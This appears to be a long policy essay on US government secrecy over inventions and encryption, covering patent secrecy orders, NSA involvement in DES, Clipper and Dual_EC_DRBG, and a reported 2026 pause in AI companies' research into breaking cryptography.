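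Agencies seldom lift secrecy orders. In fiscal 2021 they lifted none of the 5,915 in force, and at the 2025 rate they would need more than two centuries to lift all existing orders. Many of these inventions belong to the government or its contractors and may well deserve long secrecy, so an order's age does not prove that it is wrong. But a yearly expiry date evidently does little to end secrecy when the agency that wanted the order also decides whether to renew it.

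### Three orders that the government withdrew

In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on Davida's encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office informed him of the secrecy order by letter, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The government lifted the order in June 1978.

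Davida's side did not use the formal remedies. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, which is evidently about this order, explained that applicants usually petitioned on the ground that too much of the material was already public. The applicant filed no petition, and action by the university's administration apparently got the order lifted.

In April 1978 the NSA evaluated Carl Nicolai's invention, a device for scrambling speech. It used spread-spectrum technology, which makes a radio signal harder to intercept by distributing it over a wide band of frequencies. A passage from the agency's internal history, which appears in the discussion under Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), describes a disagreement among NSA staff. Neither the research and engineering directorate nor the directorate that protects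 American communications saw a need to classify the device. Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, wrote that Nicolai had made sophisticated use of well-known techniques. He thought so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems existed that "it is too late to try to close the door".

The NSA's Operations directorate disagreed with Rosenblum, and Nicolai got a secrecy order. The National Academies reported that the government lifted it in October 1978. Rosenblum's memo had made the argument Nicolai needed for a petition, since prior publication is the standard ground for lifting an order, but the memo stayed inside the NSA. If the agency had been required to give Nicolai its reasons and the arguments against them, he could have contested the order on its merits.

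In the third case, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel filed a patent application on 9 July 1986. They had found a practical way for people to prove who they are without revealing information that an eavesdropper could reuse to impersonate them. On 6 January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request, according to O'Reilly's *Identification Schemes*.

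Landau recounts that the inventors had already presented the result at conferences, so foreign researchers knew of it. Taken literally, the rules on earlier disclosure would have required the inventors to report foreign listeners to the Patent Office without telling those listeners why. The government lifted the order after the inventors sought help from influential people. Landau thinks the NSA probably intervened for them, though nobody would confirm it. Shamir blamed the order on a bureaucratic mix-up, perhaps because the application mentioned military uses without specifying them.

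If Landau is right, the government's most expert reviewer corrected a mistake by a less expert one. Current Patent Office rules might have prevented the mistake, because they bar the office from showing defence agencies any application for an invention made outside the United States.

The Army's order is the clearest false alarm of the three, since secrecy could no longer achieve anything. Nicolai's is nearly as clear, given what the NSA's specialists thought. For Davida's device, the record shows only that the government lifted the order, possibly to avoid a fight with a university. These cases come from a field whose researchers were in open conflict with the government and had journalists' attention. An engineer with an unglamorous invention and no institution behind them would have had a harder time getting an order lifted.

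### What an inventor can recover

The Act entitles inventors to compensation for the damage an order does and for any government use of the invention. They must apply to the agency that asked for the order, and they can claim damages only once the Patent Office has found that the application would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for more.

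In 1958 a federal appeals court saw in the Act a "strong concern that inventors be encouraged to discover inventions having military value". But the House Committee on Government Operations, which held the 1980 hearings, concluded that the right to compensation appeared "more illusory than real". Its report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), covered secret inventions, public cryptography and atomic energy data. Nestor quotes both the court and the committee.

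Proving damages is a large part of the difficulty. Hansen explains that courts will not award speculative damages, and an inventor whose product has never reached the market has no sales to offer as evidence. If the secrecy order kept the product off the market, the government has made it illegal for the inventor to create the evidence needed to prove damages.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order in May 2014. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the court dismissed part of the case in September 2015, and the couple settled for $63,000 that December. The case shows that an inventor can get some payment, but because it ended in a settlement, we don't know what amount a court would have considered fair.

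Money is also the only remedy that inventors have much prospect of getting from a court. Hansen, who has practised patent law for more than 25 years without meeting a secrecy order, says that inventors cannot go to court to have one lifted. In 2013 the Federation of American Scientists thought orders on private inventors were open to challenge under the First Amendment, because they restrain speech in advance, but knew of no such challenge that had reached a court. Nestor notes that secrecy makes it hard to litigate while an order is in force, and that once the agency lifts the order, a court may find that the inventor no longer has standing, the personal stake needed to sue. Nestor proposes preserving standing for inventors who could not bring their claim while the order was in force.

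### Errors that the record can and cannot show

The government justifies the system by pointing out that other countries can read American patents. In August 2025 the White House, explaining why patent examiners should lose their union rights, called effective review essential for keeping inventions with military uses out of enemy hands. The examiners' union (POPA) and the weather service union (NWSEO) sued. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) answers that the Patent Office only refers applications to the defence agencies, which decide whether an invention is dangerous.

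In a later motion, the unions said that just 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do the screening and spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The unions had a reason to make the task sound small, but their figures are plausible. At two minutes each, 600,000 applications a year would take each of the 25 examiners about 800 hours, less than half a full-time job.

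In the system's defence, it has imposed only about 16 orders a year on private inventors since 2020. Many orders are also mild. In 2024, 145 of the 356 were of the type that mainly controls exports. Tegtmeyer told the House committee that the Patent Office guards against unjustified orders by telling the agencies when it knows that someone has already published the information. In 1979 the agencies withdrew 15 orders for this reason without a petition from the inventor. That is a large number compared with the 43 orders that year on applications without classification markings, though some of the withdrawn orders may have dated from earlier years.

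An inventor's protest can expose a false alarm. So can a second office with different knowledge, at least when the mistake is about what is already public. Neither check works well when the agency has overestimated the danger of an unpublished invention. The inventor needs permission to show it to an independent expert and may not know what worried the agency. Officials risk blame if they release a dangerous invention, but they face almost no consequences for renewing an unnecessary order unless the inventor claims compensation.

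When an agency lifts an order, outsiders may be able to see the invention it covered. The Federation lists only six patents granted to formerly secret applications in fiscal 2014 and three in 2015. Nine patents are too few to show how many of the thousands of remaining orders are justified, and they may not be typical, since agencies presumably release the least sensitive inventions first.

Misses are harder to count. When a reviewer wrongly passes an application and the Patent Office grants the patent, anyone can read it, but an outsider would not know which of millions of patents the reviewers should have stopped, or whether a foreign military had used one. The NSA overlooked RSA in a grant proposal, and historians know this because RSA became famous and the agency later wrote about its mistake. The yearly patent figures don't identify such mistakes. When the Federation of American Scientists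 published the count for 2011, it noted that there was no "figure of merit" to confirm that the orders were valid.

Some inventions also become public before the screeners see them. Nestor notes that American law makes exceptions that let inventors publish up to a year before they apply and still get a patent, and that a reform in force since 2013 widened them, particularly for disclosures abroad. A secrecy order can stop these inventors from saying more, but it cannot take back what they have already published. Nestor would narrow the exceptions for inventions that fall under the Act and tell inventors more about which subjects are likely to bring an order, because without a warning they cannot know to keep quiet before they file.

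## What did secret review of public encryption standards catch and miss?

Reviewers' mistakes are easier to trace in encryption standards than in patents, because the government usually publishes the standards and outside researchers then spend years trying to break them. In three cases between the 1970s and 2014, the NSA reviewed or designed encryption for public use and kept its reasons secret. Much of what it caught, missed or concealed later became public.

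### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) publicly asked for an encryption method to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted the best candidate, and the NSA evaluated it at the Bureau's request. The Bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits under a secret key of 56 bits. In each of sixteen rounds, the cipher mixes half of the block with part of the key and looks up the result in eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that everything else in the cipher is linear, so an attacker could trivially break it if the tables were linear too. The security of DES therefore depended on the numbers in the tables.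 The government published the numbers but not IBM's rules for choosing them, and many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that the NSA could exploit.

Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables at IBM, revealed that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that academics had not yet discovered. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes both with the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker can then follow the difference into the tables without knowing the key. If a table often turns a particular difference into the same new difference, the attacker can predict the difference's path through the whole cipher and work back to the key.

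IBM's rules made such predictions unreliable. For any difference between two inputs, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same difference between outputs. Other rules forced a difference to spread to more tables as it moved through the rounds. The best path left to an attacker had a probability of about one in 234 for every two rounds. To get through the twelve rounds that matter, the attacker needs this to happen six times in a row, which has a probability of about one in 160 trillion. The attack on DES that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published therefore needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible.

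Academics began to publish the technique only in 1990, about sixteen years after the insiders knew it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because explaining the tables would have revealed the technique to other countries.

But the designers did not foresee linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It looks for simple sums of input and output bits that agree more often than they would by chance. IBM had checked each output bit of a table separately but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, had not checked combinations of them. Matsui's attack needed about a tenth as much encrypted text as Biham and Shamir's and did not require the attacker to choose the messages, but it was still harder than trying every key.

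### Why the key was too short

IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had a 128-bit key. The company first proposed 64 bits for the standard and ended up with 56. In 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. According to the NSA's own history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables against every attack except a search of all the keys, while trying to get the key down to 48 bits, and the two sides compromised on 56.

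Outsiders could not assess the tables properly, but they could estimate how long it would take to try every key. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. At a public workshop in 1976, officials from the Bureau said their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try them all. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and need another six months to ten years for the search. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish the search in a day.

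In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted had expected DES to remain adequate for at least five to ten years. As far as anyone knows they were right, but banks and companies were still using it two decades after that forecast. Searching for a 64-bit key would have taken the same machine 256 times as long, about twenty months.

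In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review of NIST by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that he knew of no technical reason to shorten the key, since a 64-bit version would have been just as fast. He thought the cut might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives, because the agency had fixed a weakness that any clever adversary might discover but left one that, at first, only a rich organisation could exploit.

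### What the Clipper reviewers were not asked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the government presented in April 1993. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key and was classified. To let police decrypt calls, the chip began each one by sending a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. Two agencies would each hold half of the secret needed to decrypt that copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

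Since the public could not examine Skipjack, the president offered outside experts access to the classified details. NIST invited eleven people, and six declined. The other five published their findings that July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking the cipher. They also calculated that 36 years would pass before searching all its keys cost as little as searching all DES keys did in 1993.

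The experts had about five weeks. They acknowledged that they could not match the scale of the NSA's evaluation in that time, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. Dozens of NSA staff had tried to break it, many for a year or more. The five also ran their own tests on an NSA computer, with help from NSA programmers. Two of them were not disinterested, since Walter Tuchman had worked on DES at IBM and David Maher was helping AT&T put the chip in its telephone device.

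Still, their verdict on the cipher held up. Soon after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, outside cryptographers found an attack that worked on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds but not on the full cipher. It took this public analysis to reveal how thin the security margin was.

The interim report covered only the cipher. The escrow system was still being designed, so the experts postponed their judgement of the whole system to a later report. They had established that an eavesdropper would not break Skipjack, but not that the police could always decrypt messages encrypted with it. They noted that anyone who learned the secret cipher could build a compatible device that gave the police no access, and cited this as a reason to keep the cipher classified.

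Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to evade police access without knowing the cipher. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA lent him a card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted the sender's access field. It could not check whether the copy of the key inside was genuine, because it did not know the sender's escrowed secret. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data, with just 65,536 possible values. Blaze could therefore try random access fields until his own chip accepted one, then send that field with his message. The receiving chip would accept it too, but the police could not recover the key from it.

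NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said in June 1994 that the trick did not expose anyone's messages and, at 28 minutes, was too slow for an ordinary telephone call. NIST also said that government researchers had known the access feature could be nullified and had accepted this. If so, the designers knew about the flaw, but the public learned of it from Blaze. He had less access than the five experts, but he asked a question that they had put off. He thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

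### How a random number generator can hide a back door

Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, mainly for keys. A computer usually starts with a little true randomness and uses a fixed procedure, called a generator, to stretch it into many numbers. The computer sends some of these openly when setting up a connection and keeps others secret. If an eavesdropper can work out the generator's internal state from the public numbers, they can calculate the secret ones.

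Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA supplied for a NIST standard in 2006, uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding such points, so a computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number. Working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. The generator repeats three steps:

1. It multiplies P by its secret state and turns the result into a number, r.
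2. It multiplies Q by r and outputs most of the digits of the result.
3. It multiplies P by r to get its next secret state.

Some number e must exist such that e times Q equals P, and whoever chose Q could have chosen it in a way that let them know e. In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson's *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* showed that an eavesdropper who knows e can predict the generator's future output. The output leaves out only 16 bits, so the eavesdropper can try all 65,536 possibilities and recover the point r times Q. Multiplying that point by e gives r times P, the generator's next secret state, which determines all later output.

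Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, did not know e and could not show that anyone did. In November, Schneier explained the problem in *Wired* (*Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, 2007) and told readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. But he could not see why the NSA would bother with such an obvious possible back door, in a generator about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

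### How the generator got into the standard and stayed there

NIST staff had wondered about the constants three years earlier. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces emails from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who was working on a parallel industry standard, where Q had come from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Q could have been generated so that nobody would know the private key, but Johnson said the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

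Ferguson told the industry committee about the possible back door in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices to qualify under the new standard. The committee and NIST added an optional method for generating other points. But NIST still recommended the NSA's points and required products to include them to get official validation.

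In 2006 outside researchers found a second problem, a slight bias in the generator's output. The usual fix, outputting fewer bits, would also have made the back door impractical. The NSA said that no fix was necessary, and NIST agreed. After Schneier's article, NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

By the end of 2007, according to Bernstein and colleagues, public cryptographers considered the generator dead. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely sold software library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that set this default. More than 50 NIST-validated products included the generator, although NIST pointed out that this did not prove it was widely used. Open scrutiny had found the flaw within about a year of the generator's publication, but had not led to its removal from these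 products.

In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) described an effort that used supercomputers, court orders and private persuasion. The *New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in the 2006 standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. It withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

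The outside review of NIST that year concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Felten, one of the review's seven experts, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. He found that NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively" to the NSA. Nobody on NIST's staff had been an expert in elliptic curves. In a draft of the industry standard, Kelsey had marked the passage on such generators as the limit of his competence and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys". A NIST staff member told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a back door, but should have asked whether to standardise something that could have one.

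Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, added that the editing committee had ignored or minimised outside comments. NIST promised to credit the NSA whenever it was a co-author, answer every public comment and hire more cryptographers. Kelsey doubted that new procedures alone would prevent another case like Dual EC DRBG.

Outsiders can also take over a back door. Juniper Networks had used the generator in its NetScreen network devices. According to *On Juniper backdoor* (2015), an unknown party got into the company's code in 2012 and changed only the generator's parameters. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found that changing one parameter let an attacker decrypt private connections just by listening to them.

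### What public competitions caught

NIST had already used an open competition to replace DES. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), then published the fifteen candidates that qualified, along with their designers' reasoning. The competitors had a strong incentive to attack one another's work. Cryptographers found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's candidate, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. The 2014 review urged NIST to use open competitions wherever appropriate.

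In 2016 NIST started a similar process for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates for the first round. In 2022 researchers broke two that had lasted for years. In February Ward Beullens of IBM published an attack on Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures. The attack could recover a key for Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. In July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round weeks before.

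The competition worked as intended, since researchers broke both candidates before they became standards. But Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, and Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE relied on a theorem published in 1997. Many capable people had studied both schemes without finding the flaws. An intelligence agency could have known either attack for years, as IBM and the NSA had with differential cryptanalysis.

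### Help and sabotage looked the same

Anyone who examined DES in 1977 or Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 saw unexplained numbers that a secret agency had influenced. The secret in DES was a defence, while the one in Dual_EC_DRBG was almost certainly a back door. In both cases outsiders heard that the reasons were sensitive, which an honest or a dishonest agency would have said.

The NSA's willingness to use a product itself did not prove that the product had no back door, either. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG unchanged partly because the Defense Department was already using it. But if only the NSA holds the key to a back door, the department is not exposed to its enemies unless one of them steals the key or replaces the constants.

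Rejecting everything the agency worked on would also have been a mistake. Biham and Shamir found that DES with randomly chosen tables would have been much easier to break, so a suspicious engineer who replaced the tables with random ones in 1977 would have weakened the cipher.

The NSA also chose the starting values, or seeds, for elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. Felten worked out that if the agency knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds and submitted one that produced a weak curve. There is no evidence that it did, but nobody outside the agency can rule it out. NIST could have removed the doubt by choosing the seeds itself through a public random procedure.

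### Ciphers and AI models

NSA staff testing an AI model may have the same kind of advantage as the designers of DES. If a model found an attack known only to the agency, they would recognise it, while an outside tester might not see its importance. As with DES, an outsider who learns that the NSA wants a model delayed cannot tell whether it found a danger or wants to keep a useful tool to itself. And as with Clipper, a review can correctly answer a narrow question, such as how well a model can hack, without showing whether its safeguards work.

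Results are harder to check for a frontier model than for a cipher. A short document fully specifies DES, and every correct copy gives the same output for the same message and key, so anyone can repeat a published attack. A frontier model is an enormous set of numbers produced by training, and nobody can fully explain its behaviour. Its abilities also vary with its tools and any later training, so a repeated test may not give the same result.

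Cryptographers also have a clear definition of success, because a cipher counts as broken if someone finds a method faster than trying every key. There is no equivalent definition for a dangerous model. When many experts fail to break a published cipher for years, that is good evidence of its strength, although SIKE shows that it isn't proof. A few testers who fail to get a dangerous result from a model in 30 days may not have tried the right approach.

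The public waited twenty years to learn why the DES tables were designed as they were, and seven years for the memos on Dual_EC_DRBG to appear. Both standards were still in use, so the answers mattered. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, and researchers could check an old review's conclusion only if somebody had kept the model and the test results.

Designers can also publish a good cipher without weakening it. The five Clipper experts concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, although the government wanted to keep the algorithm secret for other reasons. Publishing the parameters of a dangerous AI model would give others its dangerous capabilities, and developers could train their models to do well on published test questions. The AES competition therefore can't be copied directly to review such models, although outsiders could still examine the rules and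 the reasoning behind a threshold.

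## What has happened since AI began finding weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026, as in the late 1970s, the NSA had to deal with outside research that might break codes. This time the research came from AI companies using unreleased models. The companies told the agency about their progress, the agency asked them to pause, and the public learned of it only months later. This is the closest recent parallel to the review of cryptography papers in the 1980s.

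### Private warnings and a pause

AI companies had already published some cryptography research. In July 2026 Anthropic released two attacks, one on a shortened version of AES and one on a scheme whose parameters differed from those proposed for real use. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that he found the second attack particularly concerning because it extended tools specialists already knew and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In October OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

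The companies kept their more serious findings private. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been discussing these findings with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

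VandeHei names no sources, but Reuters got a similar account from two anonymous people. In Geo News' version, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), one of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Google nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. It is less clear when OpenAI pulled back, but on 30 November The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography.

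Some cryptography research may have continued during the pause. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Anthropic also published new cryptography papers on 30 November, well into its reported pause, though it may have finished them earlier, or the NSA may not have asked it to hold them back. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied, but Reuters' sources said all three had paused.

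### The warning of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks, to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It disclosed that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Together with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, the agency also said that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

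Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the three AI developers, backed the call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning is "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

In its detailed guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for national security systems. Websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies widely use some of them. The agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. For systems that operators could not yet upgrade, it suggested temporarily using larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key.

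Some of this advice was due anyway. In June Trump had signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with earlier deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The NSA had announced its own post-quantum measures on 1 October. The December advisory also came a month before a 1 January deadline in the agency's existing plan, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Readers of the guidance therefore cannot tell which parts respond to the new discoveries.

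The warning still had large effects. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report from The Register in which British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway.

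### What the companies found and what remains safe

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed" and lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that corrects a programming error would not remove them. The owners of affected systems have to switch to a different cryptographic method.

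NIST's post-quantum standards also help, because they rest on different mathematics. The companies said their findings did not affect these standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They still moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Because that step is costly, it is better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than the wording of their statement.

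Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods, and outsiders have been guessing. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of the guesses. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that a widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

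The post-quantum standards are also open to some doubt. Several of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Anthropic's papers of 30 November were about lattice cryptography. The company had shown the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publication. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. The best available advice is still to move to those standards, but people will want to know whether AI can find more weaknesses, and a pause in AI cryptography research makes that harder to find out.

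Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, points out that NIST's reassurance seems to cover only the published lattice papers, not the private findings. This is odd because CAISI, one of the two bodies the companies reportedly told about those findings, is part of NIST. It is not public whether CAISI passed the information to the people who write the encryption standards.

Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to the information if they spoke. Without their help, an organisation cannot easily decide which systems to replace first. Soghoian fears a panicked migration that causes outages and costs more than a planned one. The companies and the government have a reason to stay silent, because naming a weak method would show attackers where to look. But attackers already get some of this information from the hints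 of people like Prince, and hospitals and banks have to act on rumours.

### The rules that the NSA is weighing

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research and had shared proposals with the companies. Its two sources described three measures:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance, the government's permission to handle secrets, to do sensitive cryptography work.
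- The NSA would get a "first look" at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods.

In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Customers may therefore lose this use of the models even if the government never makes a rule.

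Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. In *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) could not independently verify the Reuters report. Employers often require clearances for staff on sensitive government contracts, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

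None of the powers the government has used in similar cases fits well. A secrecy order needs a patent application. Executive Order 14409 deals with models rather than mathematical findings, and Section 3 disclaims any licensing requirement. The Commerce Department's export controls might reach foreign staff and customers, but the reported proposals come from the NSA. Forcing companies to show the government their findings before publication could also revive the First Amendment objection to prior restraint. If the companies agree to the terms, however, the courts may never have to consider that objection.

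The Public Cryptography Study Group designed a voluntary system that also gave the NSA an early look at research, but authors could refuse and had somewhere to take a dispute. The reports on the new proposals mention neither option.

The NSA replied publicly on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies. The passages reproduced in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) do not mention the pause or the proposed rules. The denial is hard to reconcile with a pause at three companies, unless the NSA meant only that AI development as a whole was continuing.

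### Who should decide

On a podcast released on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's role in deciding how companies do code-breaking research and "who sees what when". He called such research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government has such a strong interest in it.

A good reason for this view is that an AI company may know how an attack works without knowing which military systems depend on the method it breaks. But the NSA is interested in reading other people's messages as well as protecting American ones, so its strong interest alone doesn't make it a good judge of what the public needs.

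Altman addressed who should decide but left open whether a pause is wise, and one can accept the government's authority while thinking it is using that authority badly. A day earlier, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also defended attempts to break encryption as the way people come to trust it.

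Soghoian thinks the restrictions are bound to fail because foreign companies would continue the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The evidence supports him on how likely rediscovery is. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and Anthropic's July attack relied on known tools. In the 1970s, academics took only a few years to repeat GCHQ's secret discovery of public-key cryptography.

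### Whether a pause buys useful time

A pause could still be worthwhile without a permanent monopoly if it gave people time to replace the weak methods. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap held for cryptography, a Chinese laboratory could, by about January 2027, reach the point where Anthropic stopped in October. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to replacements months after that, and the federal deadlines are years away. But the estimate is of models' general ability, and a laboratory would also need to direct enough experts and computing power at the right problem.

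Even a short delay has some value. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. Moving to a new encryption method does not protect messages that someone has already copied, but many secrets matter less as they get older. A delay also reduces how much finished work a spy could steal, which is a separate danger from independent discovery. It offers less protection if the spy steals the model, because the spy could then continue the research.

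The pause hurts defenders while it lasts. By early December it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, just when people most wanted to know how weak older encryption methods were. Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports similar arguments from other industry figures and independent experts.

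Castro cites the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG as precedents. The comparison is imperfect because the government supplied both designs, while nobody has reported that it planted the weaknesses found in 2026. The government has also warned people to move to new encryption. But in both earlier cases, the public learned of a flaw because researchers outside the government were free to look for it and publish.

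Castro wants to preserve responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. This works best when the fix is quick, but replacing the encryption in banks, satellites and government networks takes years. A researcher who waited until all of it was replaced would in effect be keeping the finding secret, so supporters of open research still have to say how much detail to publish, and when.

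### Researchers who are not American

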